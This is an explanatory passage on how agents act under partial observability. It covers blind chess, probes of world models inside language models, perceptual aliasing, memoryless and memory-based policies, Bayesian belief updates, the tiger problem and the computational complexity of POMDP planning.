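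In the hardest version, the agent always plays White and never touches a black piece, so it has to infer that black pieces exist. One clue is that they obstruct White's pieces differently than white pieces do. A rook has to stop before a white piece, but it can capture a black piece by moving onto its square. Dobrev suggests that the agent should assume the opponent obeys the same rules and wants the agent to lose, without trying to model how the opponent thinks.

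The full list of moves still determines where the pieces are, but the agent cannot work this out until it has learned the starting position and the rules.

### Do language models keep track of the board?

A language model trained only on lists of moves is in much the same situation as Dobrev's blind player. Dobrev's claim that language models cannot play chess because they cannot understand the position is out of date. Pricope cites a chess rating of 1745 for GPT-6 Astra at a higher setting than the one he tested. Whether such models keep track of the board is a separate question, which researchers have studied by looking inside smaller ones.

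The first well-known study used Othello, a game in which placing a disc turns over any opposing discs trapped in a line. Li and colleagues trained a small model, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves without showing it the rules or a board. They then trained *probes*, small separate programs that read the board from the model's internal activity. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the probes recovered the board. When the researchers edited the internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. But these probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. Later researchers found that a simple linear probe could recover the board, provided the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

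High probe accuracy can still be misleading, because anyone who knows who placed each disc can guess much of the board without working out which discs have flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with such guesses. A linear probe for black and white was right about 74 percent of the time, which was worse than guessing from the placements. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 98.6 percent of the time and closed 92 percent of the gap between the guesses and a perfect score. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compared several language models trained on Othello and found that they had learned surprisingly similar board features.

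In chess, Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, tested board tracking directly. They trained networks on ten million human games to give the full position after every move, including the castling rights and the other FEN fields. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 parts of it were right. Walker and Lyons describe chess as fully observed, but their networks saw only the moves, and they left out the earlier positions that a claim of repetition requires. They also tested the networks on games of random legal moves. The largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored as follows:

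| Test games | Positions given exactly right |
|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95 to 99.99 percent |
| Random games, cut to the lengths of human games | 96.60 to 99.03 percent |
| Random games at full length | From 61 percent to about 80 percent |

The rules are the same in all three tests, so a network that had fully learned them would do equally well in each. The lower scores on random games suggest that the networks relied partly on patterns common in human games. Among the smallest networks, those that compress the past into a running memory did much better than one that can look back at every earlier move (a transformer, the usual design for language models).

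*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) studied 24 chess models whose main task was to predict moves. The ones with the most training data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary test games. Balogh and Jelasity then had an opponent choose legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. This opponent forced every model into an illegal move in at least some games, and most models in nearly all games. One of the most robust models, trained on 16 million human games, failed in a little under 40 percent of games that began with familiar openings and in 86 percent of games that began with 30 random moves by each player.

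Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from these models. When a model made an illegal move, the board that the probe recovered often showed that the move was illegal. For the model trained on 16 million games, it did so for about 80 percent of the illegal moves in one test. In these cases, the model's memory state contained enough information to reject the move. Training models to report the board as well as predict moves barely changed how often they failed.

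This seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, where changing the internal board changed the moves, possibly because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer of each model, while the Othello researchers edited middle layers. The chess models may use an internal board in earlier layers that has little influence by the last layer.

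## When different situations look the same

In two of the chess games above, the boards were identical, but White could capture *en passant* in only one. Researchers use the term *perceptual aliasing* for cases like this, where two different world states give the same observation. Aliasing is harmless when the same action is right in both states. A hotel guest who can't tell the third floor from the fourth will still find the stairs if they are to the left of the lift on both. It becomes a problem when the right action differs between the states, because the agent can't choose correctly from the current observation alone.

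Situations that look the same cause the most trouble for a *memoryless agent*, whose action depends only on its current observation. Its memory rule q(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ) reduces to q(Mₜ | Oₜ), so its memory keeps nothing from earlier observations. A light-emitting diode is nearly memoryless, since it lights up when there is a voltage across it, regardless of what happened a second earlier. An incandescent bulb is less memoryless because its filament stays hot for a moment, and the heat affects its brightness and electrical resistance.

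### Three states and a coin

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example leading up to a theorem about what capable agents must know about their world. The agent starts in state s1 and must reach s3. It has two actions, a and b, and s1 and s2 look the same to it.

| State | Observation | Action a | Action b |
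|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | o1 | Moves to s2 | Stays in s1 |
| s2 | o1 | Stays in s2, or returns to s1 | Moves to s3 |
| s3 | o2 | Goal reached | Goal reached |

A memoryless agent with a fixed rule has to take the same action in s1 and s2. If it always chooses a, it never gets past s2, and if it always chooses b, it never leaves s1, so its probability of reaching the goal is zero. This is true whether action a leaves the agent in s2 or sends it back to s1.

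An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step reaches the goal with probability 1, although it has no memory either. Let E₁ and E₂ be the average number of steps it still needs from s1 and s2. Each is one step plus the average of what remains after that step:

```
If a leaves the agent in s2:
    E₂ = 1 + ½E₂
    E₁ = 1 + ½E₁ + ½E₂        so E₂ = 2 and E₁ = 4

If a sends the agent back to s1:
    E₂ = 1 + ½E₁
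    E₁ = 1 + ½E₁ + ½E₂        so E₂ = 4 and E₁ = 6
```

With one bit of memory, the agent needs exactly two steps. The bit starts at 0. When it is 0, the agent chooses a and sets the bit to 1, and when it is 1, the agent chooses b. The agent can also reconstruct the world state from the bit, since 0 corresponds to s1 and 1 to s2.

The bit helps even an agent that doesn't know whether it starts in s1 or s2. The agent can begin with b and then alternate, which takes one step from s2 and three from s1. Its memory doesn't determine the world state at the start, but remembering its last action keeps it from getting stuck.

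Choosing by coin flip works much worse when more states look alike. Suppose ten such states come in a row, the right action alternates between a and b, and every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning. With a fair coin, the agent takes 2,046 steps on average, and no biased coin gets the average below 1,024. An agent with one bit of memory still needs only ten. Flipping a coin is also risky when mistakes are permanent. In a game theory puzzle called the absent-minded driver, the driver must pass one motorway exit and take the next, which looks the same, and gets only one attempt.

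### How bad the best memoryless policy can be

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, compared policies with and without memory in an even smaller world, with two states that look the same. In state 1, action A moves the agent to state 2 and gives a reward of R, while action B leaves it in state 1 and gives a reward of −R. In state 2, B moves the agent to state 1 and gives R, while A leaves it in state 2 and gives −R.

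Let R be 1, and let each payoff count 90 percent as much as the one before, a common way to give later payoffs less weight. The totals are then:

| Policy | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| See the state and always switch | 1 at every step | 10 |
| Alternate A and B, with the worse start | −1, then 1 at every step | 8 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always choose the same action, with the better start | 1, then −1 at every step | −8 |

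Singh and colleagues conclude that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, and arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. However, these gaps grow only with the reward size R, which could be in any unit. A more informative result is that an agent with a fixed action gets the worst possible payoff at every step after the first. Alternating between actions fixes this, but the agent must know whether the step is odd or even, which Singh and colleagues count as a use of memory.

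They compare the coin to the random strategies that are best in some zero-sum games, where the opponent's action is the hidden state. The comparison is only partly right, because randomness in rock-paper-scissors keeps the opponent from predicting the player, and nothing in the two-state world tries to predict the agent. The coin helps there only because it stops the agent from repeating the same mistake forever.

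Aliasing also makes it harder to define the best policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues give an example in which two hidden states share an observation, and the action with a reward of 100 in one state has a reward of −100 in the other. No memoryless policy is best for both. A good compromise depends on how often the agent is in each state, which in general depends on the policy. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies by their average reward per step.

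Finding the best memoryless policy can take an impractical amount of computation. With four actions, there are about a million deterministic policies for ten observations and about a trillion for twenty. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, credit Michael Littman with proving in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

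Finding the best random policy is no easier. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a blind agent, which receives no observations and only has to set the probability of each action. They also showed that it is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number. Square roots appear even in the three-state example. If action a sends the agent from s2 back to s1, the best memoryless agent chooses a with probability √2 − 1, about 0.41, and needs 5.83 steps on average instead of 6.

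The best memoryless policy may also perform poorly. Kaelbling (1996) mentions an agent trying to reach a printer, which takes infinitely many steps on average under any deterministic memoryless policy. But these are worst cases, and Peshkin and colleagues point out that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observed settings.

### Notes left in the world

An agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its environment. Peshkin and colleagues describe a cart that must travel back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so each place in between looks the same on the way out as on the way back. One bit is enough here too. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right for as long as the bit is set. It clears the bit at the loading point and then drives left.

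Peshkin and colleagues put the bit outside the part of the agent that learns, and let that part read and change it. They compare this to writing a shopping list, or leaving a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work. To the learning part, the bit belongs to W and appears in the observation, so the trips out and back no longer look alike and a memoryless policy works. However, changing the bit can take a step of its own. This only delays the cart, which changes its bit at the two points it can recognise. But in the three-state example, an agent that couldn't change its bit in the same step as choosing a would see o1 and the same bit before and after the move. A fixed rule would then choose a again, and the agent would never reach the goal.

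### Why the past matters when the present is hidden

In all these examples the world has the Markov property, but the observations do not. Suppose the agent in the three-state example sees o1 and chooses b. If this is its first action, it is in s1 and will see o1 again. If it has just moved with action a, it is in s2 and will see o2. The current observation and action are the same in both cases, so only the agent's history distinguishes them.

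The effect is weaker with a noisy sensor. In the two-state example with the 80 percent sensor, suppose the current reading is 1. The next reading will also be 1 with probability 0.64 if the previous reading was 1, but only 0.56 if it was 0. If the true current state were known to be 1, the probability would be 0.68 regardless of the previous reading. A practical consequence, according to a lecture at MIT (2025), is that the choice of action seems to depend on the whole history when the state is hidden.

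A learning method that treats observations as states can therefore go wrong. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two observations lead to the same third observation. A payoff of 2 reliably follows if the agent came by one route, but not the other. The method they examined, TD(0), values each observation by its immediate payoff plus the value of the next observation. It gives both routes the same value because the next observation is the same.

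### What separates the past from the future

In a more everyday case, someone on the way to a meeting remembers copying a presentation to their laptop yesterday, but their partner has no idea whether they did. Suppose the partner puts the odds at 50:50, the laptop's owner is 99 percent sure, and the laptop's contents won't change before the meeting. Finding out what happened yesterday would then give the partner 1 bit of information about whether the presentation will be on the laptop at the meeting. It would give the owner only 0.08 bits, because the owner's memory already contains most of that information.

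Now the partner opens the laptop and sees the file. From then on, how the file got there makes no difference to either of them. Even if someone deletes it before the meeting, its absence will not be evidence that the owner forgot to copy it. Once the present state of the laptop is known, neither the past nor the future gives any further information about the other.

For a memoryless agent, the world state alone always does this. The diagram of the model loses the line from one memory state to the next:

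```
world     W1 -----------> W2 -----------> W3
            \            /  \            /
             O1        A1    O2        A2
                \    /          \    /
memory            M1              M2
```

Every path from step 1 to step 3 now passes through W2. The rules give the same answer. To predict the next world state, add up over every observation o, memory state m and action a:

```
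p(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, past) = Σ σ(o | Wₜ) · q(m | o) · π(a | m) · p(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, a)
```

Nothing earlier than Wₜ appears on the right. If the agent has a memory, q(m | o) becomes q(m | Mₜ₋₁, o), so the right side also depends on the past through Mₜ₋₁. The future is then independent of the past only given both Wₜ and Mₜ. For example, suppose that the one-bit agent in the three-state world is in s2. If it has just come from s1, its bit is 1, and it will choose b and reach the goal. If it started in s2, its bit is 0, and it will choose a and miss the goal. Someone who knows only the world state can therefore still learn something about the future from the past.

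To everyone else, this bit is hidden state. Similarly, people who share a secret handshake can predict each other's responses because they remember what they agreed, while an outsider who sees the same room and the same people cannot. In the model, each agent's W includes the memories of all the other agents, so a memory that helps its owner predict the world can make the world less predictable for others.

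### Whether anything beyond the full history helps

An agent that remembers its full history might still gain from private notes, such as its past reasoning or the result of a coin toss that nobody else saw. These notes might help it coordinate its actions over time, for example by sticking to a plan that it chose at random. By the data-processing inequality, they contain no more information about the world than the history does, because they come from that history and the agent's own randomness.

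Alexander proved in *Private memory confers no advantage* that for every agent with private memory, there is an equivalent agent that uses only the history of observations and actions. In any environment, the two agents have the same probability of producing any given finite history. If the observations include rewards, the agents also have the same expected total reward.

The proof is easy when neither the actions nor the notes are random, because the second agent can work out the notes by rerunning the first agent on the history. It doesn't even need to remember its own actions, since the observations determine them. Random notes are harder, because the history may not reveal what they were. Alexander has the second agent choose its next action with the probability that the first agent would choose it, given the history h:

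```
π′(a | h) = P(h followed by a) / P(h)
```

Here P(h) is the probability that the first agent takes the actions in h when it receives the observations in h. Suppose the first agent privately tosses a coin at the start to pick one of two habits. With one habit it chooses action a with probability 0.9 each time, and with the other it chooses a with probability 0.1. Its first action is a with probability 0.5, and its first two actions are both a with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. After one a, the second agent therefore chooses a again with probability 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. After two, the probability rises to 0.89. The second agent produces each sequence of actions with the same probability as the first, without the private coin toss.

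The same cancellation happens for any agent. When the probabilities of successive actions are multiplied, each P(h) in a numerator cancels the P(h) in the next denominator, which leaves the first agent's probability for the whole sequence. The environment contributes the same factor for both agents because it does not receive the notes. The proof relies on this, so it does not apply to environments that can simulate the agent, which Alexander excludes.

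Without notes, the second agent also needs more computation. Even if the set of possible notes is finite, the number of cases it may have to check grows exponentially with the length of the history. The result also assumes that the agent remembers everything. An agent with a finite memory has to choose what to store, and randomness in the memory itself can then help.

Ivanov (2025), in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, constructed a world in which the agent must repeatedly imagine a token moving at random along a row of ten squares and report where it ends up. An agent with ten memory states and random updates can do this perfectly by moving the token in its memory. A finite deterministic memory eventually fails, because the sequences of moves get longer and require more distinct sets of odds for the token's final position than the memory has states. The world tests the answers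 statistically and rewards or punishes the agent by amounts that grow without limit.

Ivanov showed that when payoffs are bounded, a larger deterministic memory can come as close as desired to the payoff of a random one. The larger memory includes a clock, with a separate copy of each memory state for each of the first t steps. Each random choice then comes up at most once in a run, so the agent can replace it with whichever option has the higher expected payoff. The coin in the three-state world was useful only because the agent faced the same choice repeatedly and couldn't tell one occasion from the next. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and each counts 90 percent as much as the one before, a deterministic memory with 88 states can come within 0.1 of the total payoff of any two-state random memory.

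## Beliefs in place of the hidden world state

An agent that remembers its full history has all the information it could use, but the history grows at every step, and much of it soon stops mattering. The agent can instead keep a *belief state*, b, the probability of each world state given the history. The belief state usually doesn't identify the true world state. The agent can update it from the latest action and observation without revisiting the earlier history.

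### Predict, then correct

Suppose an agent with belief b takes action a and then observes o. It computes its new belief, b′, in two steps:

```
Predict:   f(w′)  = Σ_w p(w′ | w, a) · b(w)
Correct:   b′(w′) = σ(o | w′) · f(w′) / Σ_v σ(o | v) · f(v)
```

The predict step moves the belief forward in time. For each possible next state w′, it adds up the probabilities of reaching w′ from each starting state, weighted by how likely the agent thought that starting state was. The correct step applies Bayes' theorem. The probability that the world is now in w′ and the agent observes o is σ(o | w′) · f(w′), and dividing by the total over all states makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Because of the Markov property, neither step uses any information from before the old belief.

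Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with an agent in a corridor of four squares. The agent recognises the third square, which is its goal, but the other three look the same. When it tries to move, it goes the right way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and it stays put if a wall is in the way. It starts in one of the three other squares, each equally likely, and heads east twice without seeing the goal:

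| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

For the first move, the prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then sees that it is not at the goal, which rules out square 3, and the correction step divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.667. The agent makes the same observation after the second move. That observation fits three of the four squares, but the agent now has good reason to think it is in square 4 because it knows which moves it attempted.

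*The Bayesian Agent* gives the same update, except that its memory rule does not receive the action. The predict step therefore averages over the actions the agent might have chosen, weighted by π. If the agent always chooses the same action for a given belief, there is nothing to average and the two versions agree. They differ for an agent that picks a direction at random and then forgets which one.

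### What the belief keeps and what it discards

Statisticians call any function of the data a *statistic*. A statistic of the agent's history is *sufficient* for the world state if the full history adds no further information about that state. The belief is sufficient almost by definition, since it lists the probability of each world state given the full history. It is also enough to compute the probability of every future observation under any plan, because the future depends on the past only through the present world state and what the agent does next.

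The belief is also a *minimal* sufficient statistic, which means that the agent cannot discard anything more without losing information about the world. If another memory is sufficient, the probabilities of the world states given that memory must equal their probabilities given the full history, which are the belief. The agent can therefore compute the belief from any sufficient memory, so a memory that treats two histories with different beliefs as the same is not sufficient.

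If the state in the two-state example never changed, the readings 1, 0, 1 would give the same belief as a single 1, because the 0 would cancel one of the 1s. An agent that forgot which of these histories occurred would lose no information about the state. *The Bayesian Agent* describes two kinds of information that the belief leaves out: sensor noise, which was never a fact about the world, and facts that are no longer true.

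"Minimal" here is relative to the whole world state. An agent with only one purpose may need much less, but what it can leave out depends on the purpose. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that, if the agent has the right model, an exact belief is enough to predict observations and to choose the best actions for any reward that depends on the hidden state. The paper adds that a memory can be enough for prediction but not for action. For example, if a pupil gets no marks back until an exam is over, remembering the date of a battle may not help the pupil predict what is on the next page, but it affects the mark.

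### Watching a state that keeps changing

In the two-state example, the hidden value flips with probability 0.2 at each step and the sensor is right with probability 0.8. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and every reading is 1. After the first reading, its belief that the state is 1 is 0.8. For the second reading, the update gives:

```
Predict:   0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
Correct:   0.8 × 0.68 / (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32) = 0.895
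```

The table continues the calculation and compares it with a state that never changes.

| Readings of 1 in a row | Belief if the state flips with probability 0.2 | Belief if the state never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.999999 |

When the state never changes, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by four, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1 to 64 to 1 and so on, and the belief gets as close to certainty as the agent likes. When the state can flip, the predict step pulls the odds back before each new reading. The belief stops rising once the two effects balance. Putting both steps into one formula for a reading of 1, and looking for a belief that the update leaves unchanged, gives:

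```
b′ = (4 + 12b) / (8 + 9b)

b = b′   when   9b² − 4b − 4 = 0,   so   b = (2 + 2√10) / 9 ≈ 0.925
```

At this ceiling, the predict step lowers the belief to 0.755, or odds of about 3.1 to 1. The next reading of 1 multiplies the odds by four, to 12.3 to 1, which returns the belief to 0.925. An agent that starts below the ceiling can never exceed it, because a higher belief before the update always gives a higher belief after it, and the update leaves a belief at the ceiling unchanged. Even if an agent knew the state for certain, its belief would fall to 0.941 after the next reading of 1, and then towards 0.925 with further readings of 1.

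Even if the agent watches forever, it therefore cannot reconstruct the state of a changing world. After the most favourable run of readings, it still has 0.38 bits of uncertainty about the state. The ceiling on its confidence would rise to 0.997 if the sensor were right 99 percent of the time or if the state flipped only once in a hundred steps on average, and either change alone would be enough. The ceiling reaches 1 only if the sensor never errs or the state never changes.

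A single reading of 0 lowers the agent's belief that the state is 1 from the ceiling of 0.925 to 0.435, making 0 the more likely state. In the two-state example, the agent's best guess always matches the latest reading, because the sensor is 80 percent reliable and the predict step never leaves the agent more than 75.5 percent sure. The guess is therefore right 80 percent of the time, exactly as often as a memoryless agent's. With memory, the agent also knows how far to trust the guess, which is 92.5 percent likely to be right after a long run of matching readings but only 56.5 percent likely just after the run breaks.

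Kaelbling and colleagues consider an agent that remembers only the most probable world state. They conclude that this is not enough in general, because a lost agent should try to find out where it is, for example by asking for directions or reading a map. In the two-state example, an agent that remembered only the most probable state would gain nothing from its memory.

### Listening for the tiger

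The agent's best action depends on how confident it is about the tiger's location in the tiger problem, an example from the same article that has become a standard test case. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After it opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

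Let b be the probability that the tiger is behind the left door. The immediate value of each action is then:

```
Open the right door:   10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100
Open the left door:    10(1 − b) − 100b = 10 − 110b
Listen:                −1
```

At even odds, opening either door is worth −45 on average. If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, b rises to 0.85. The tiger is now probably on the left, but opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5 on average. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, b rises to 0.97 and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7, or 4.7 after subtracting the 2 points lost by listening twice. If the two reports disagree, the agent is back at even odds and has lost 2 points. With one action left, listening is the best choice for any belief between 0.10 and 0.90.

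With two actions left, the agent gains nothing by opening a door straight away, however sure it is. A new tiger would replace the old one, leaving the agent with one action and no idea which door to avoid. With no limit on the number of actions, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes 2.7 reports on average and earns about 4 points per tiger.

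An agent that faces only one tiger and is in no hurry should wait for a lead of three reports, which would earn it 5.2 points on average. When there is always another tiger, the extra listening delays the next reward, so a lead of two earns more per action (1.08 points, against 0.98 for a lead of three).

If hearing is only 65 percent reliable, the agent has to wait until one side has five more reports than the other. That takes about fifteen reports on average, and opening the door then earns only 5 points on average, so the agent loses about 10 points per tiger. It can't walk away, and listening forever would be worse.

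In the tiger problem, listening changes what the agent knows without affecting the tiger. Chess has no such move, because a player already knows the position and can learn only about the opponent. In most other settings, an action changes both the world and what the agent knows. A robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later but better informed, and one that hits a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. A POMDP therefore has no separate category for actions that gather information. The agent compares all actions by their expected total reward.

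To make that comparison, the agent can plan as if the belief were the world state. Each action and observation leads from one belief to another, and the reward of an action in a given belief is its average reward over the world states. As Kaelbling and colleagues admit, this looks odd, since the agent seems to be rewarded just for believing that things are going well. If it updates its beliefs correctly, it can't gain reward by fooling itself, because its beliefs are the true probabilities of the world states. An agent with a faulty update may plan to reach situations that it overrates.

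The values in the tiger problem also show why information helps. Each is a straight line when plotted against b, and the best available value at any b is given by the highest line. This makes a curve shaped like a shallow bowl, low in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and high at the ends. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the same is true of longer plans. New information can raise or lower the belief, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the old one. On a bowl-shaped curve, the average of the values at the new beliefs is never lower than the value at the old one. If gathering information doesn't reduce the reward, it therefore never lowers the expected value for an agent that updates correctly. If it does reduce the reward, it is worth doing only when the gain is larger than the reduction.

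### How hard planning becomes

Updating a belief takes little work if there are few world states. Choosing the best action for every belief is much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that planning can be done in time polynomial in the size of the problem when the agent can see the world state. When it can't, planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most complexity theorists expect that no polynomial-time method exists for its hardest problems.

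This result allows policies of any size, even ones too large to write down. If the policy must have a short description, planning is still hard, but less so. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that problem in the class NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. The NP part corresponds to finding a short policy among exponentially many candidates, and the PP part to calculating how well a given policy does on average, which is hard by itself.

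When an agent acts over an infinite or indefinite period with only probabilistic information about the world state, it is undecidable whether the agent has a policy that reaches a given level of performance. This means that no program can answer the question correctly for every problem, even with unlimited time. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems*. Their proof covers total reward both with and without discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight.

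This undecidability is less of an obstacle with discounting, because an agent can get as close as it likes to the best possible total by looking far enough ahead. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each counts 90 percent as much as the one before, everything after the first 66 steps adds up to less than 0.01. An agent can ignore those later steps and still get within 0.01 of the best total. The undecidable cases are those in which the best total exactly equals the level in question, so no approximation can settle which side of the level it is on. Without discounting, later payoffs keep their full weight, so the agent can't ignore them in this way.

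Some questions about unlimited periods remain decidable, such as whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1. The answer depends only on which world states are possible at each point, not on how likely they are. A world with n states has at most 2ⁿ sets of possible states, so a program can check them all, although this may take exponential time.

### What the update takes for granted

In a comment on *The Bayesian Agent*, Richard Kennaway objected that the update formula contains p and σ, while the agent receives only observations. Fox replied that the designer can build p and σ into the update rule, and the agent need not be aware of them. For example, a Mars rover's software can assume Martian gravity. Anything the designer does not know, such as the wind, becomes part of the hidden world state, and the agent learns about it as it does about everything else.

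Suppose the agent in the two-state example doesn't know whether the value flips with probability 0.2 or never changes, and considers both equally likely. The world state then has two parts, the value and the rule for how it changes. After three readings of 1, the ordinary update gives a probability of 0.57 that the value never changes and 0.956 that it is now 1. The agent doesn't need a separate learning method, but it now has to track four world states instead of two. Fox notes in his thesis that this makes planning and learning less distinct, since exploring an unknown world becomes a way to observe a hidden part of the state.

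This answers Kennaway's objection only if the true rule is among the possibilities the designer included. If the designer wrongly assumes that the value never changes, then after ten readings of 1 the agent will put the odds at about a million to one, when they should be about 12 to 1. If the value then flips, the agent needs ten more 0s than 1s to return to even odds.

Another commenter objected that there is no single Bayesian belief, because the result depends on the prior, the probabilities that the agent starts with. Suppose someone draws three jellybeans from a bowl and all three are red. If the bowl began with ten red and ten white beans, the probability that the next is red falls from 0.5 to 7/17, or 0.41. If a monkey filled the bowl by picking red or white at random with equal probability, it stays at 0.5. If the proportion of red beans was completely unknown, it rises to 0.8.

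Fox accepted that no prior is uniquely justified, but argued that once the prior and the observations are fixed, only one belief is correct. Fox also argued that people can call an update "wrong" only by the standard of their own information. A third commenter replied that when people update in opposite directions, somebody is moving away from the truth, even if nobody knows who. Both points hold, because Bayes' theorem determines what an agent should conclude from its assumptions, and an agent that applies it consistently can still be mistaken.

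In a changing world, an agent's prior beliefs about the starting state soon stop mattering. In the two-state example, if one agent starts at even odds and another starts 99 percent sure that the value is 0, then after five readings of 1 their beliefs that the value is 1 are 0.925 and 0.919. Prior assumptions about how the world changes keep mattering, because the agent uses them again at every predict step.

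The belief can also take more space to store than the history it replaces. Stuart Armstrong commented that the argument doesn't show when the information compresses to a sensible size. In the two-state example, the exact beliefs after one, two, three and four readings of 1 are 4/5, 17/19, 56/61 and 229/248. The fractions keep getting longer, while the history grows by only one digit per reading. A world with a thousand hidden switches has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and a table with a probability for each would not fit in any computer, whereas a year of readings might fit on a memory stick.

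The belief is a function of the history, so it never contains more information than the history does. Fox uses this to show that an agent can reach at most as many beliefs as there are histories, which is still exponentially many. Covering all conceivable beliefs with a grid is no better, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of world states. With ten world states and ten divisions along each edge, the grid has a billion cells.

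In some worlds, an agent can store its belief as just an average and a spread. This method, the Kalman filter, works when everything changes linearly and all the noise follows a bell curve, because the belief then follows a bell curve too. But Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it would not suit their lost robot, which might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single bell curve would centre on the floors in between. Most agents have to use some kind of approximation.

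### Belief states inside trained networks

An agent might also learn to update beliefs without anyone programming Bayes' theorem into it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this in small transformers they trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. They generated the sequences from processes with a hidden state, so they could calculate the correct belief at every point and compare it with the network's internal activity.

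One of the processes, Mess3, resembles the two-state example but has three hidden states, and the symbols A, B and C are noisy evidence of which one is current. A belief about the state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal inside this triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from 64 numbers inside the network to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually as the network was trained. It was still there when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

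A linear map can work because the probability of any future observation is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, as *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains in its study of a transformer trained on poker games. In the two-state example, the next reading is 1 with probability 0.68b + 0.32(1 − b). A network that stores its belief in a simple form can therefore compute its predictions directly from it.

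This also makes Mess3 a weak test. In Mess3, as in the two-state example, the probabilities for the next symbol determine the belief. Any network that predicts the next symbol well must contain those probabilities, so finding the belief in a network may only show that the network has learned to predict the next symbol.

A better test needs a process in which different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. One such process endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random choice between the two. An observer who has just joined and doesn't know the position in the cycle thinks the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So does an observer who has seen only a 1 and then a 0. But if the next symbol is 0, the second observer knows that a 1 will follow, while the newcomer gives this a probability of 2/3. A network that represented only the probabilities of the next symbol could treat the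 two situations as the same.

Shai and colleagues ran such a test on a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. For each pair of beliefs, they measured the distance between the network's internal representations. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31 percent. The network had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. The researchers had to combine all the layers to find the full set of beliefs. They had expected the final layer not to contain it, since that layer only has to produce the next symbol.

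Later work used text closer to ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text whose content depended on a hidden state with eight values. A linear probe could read an ideal observer's beliefs from the model, with some noise. The probe also worked fairly well on a comparison model that had seen as much of all eight states, because a long enough stretch of text reveals which state is active. The fit was about 0.08 better for the first model, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper attributes this difference to learning how one state leads to the next (the predict step). Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognising the current state.

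*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examined language models that had learned to imitate a Bayesian assistant, which infers a user's preferences over several rounds of choosing flights. Probes of the models' internal activity found beliefs consistent with the assistant's, both before and after the final round. By the last layer, the models' probabilities for the three flights on offer were also close to the assistant's.

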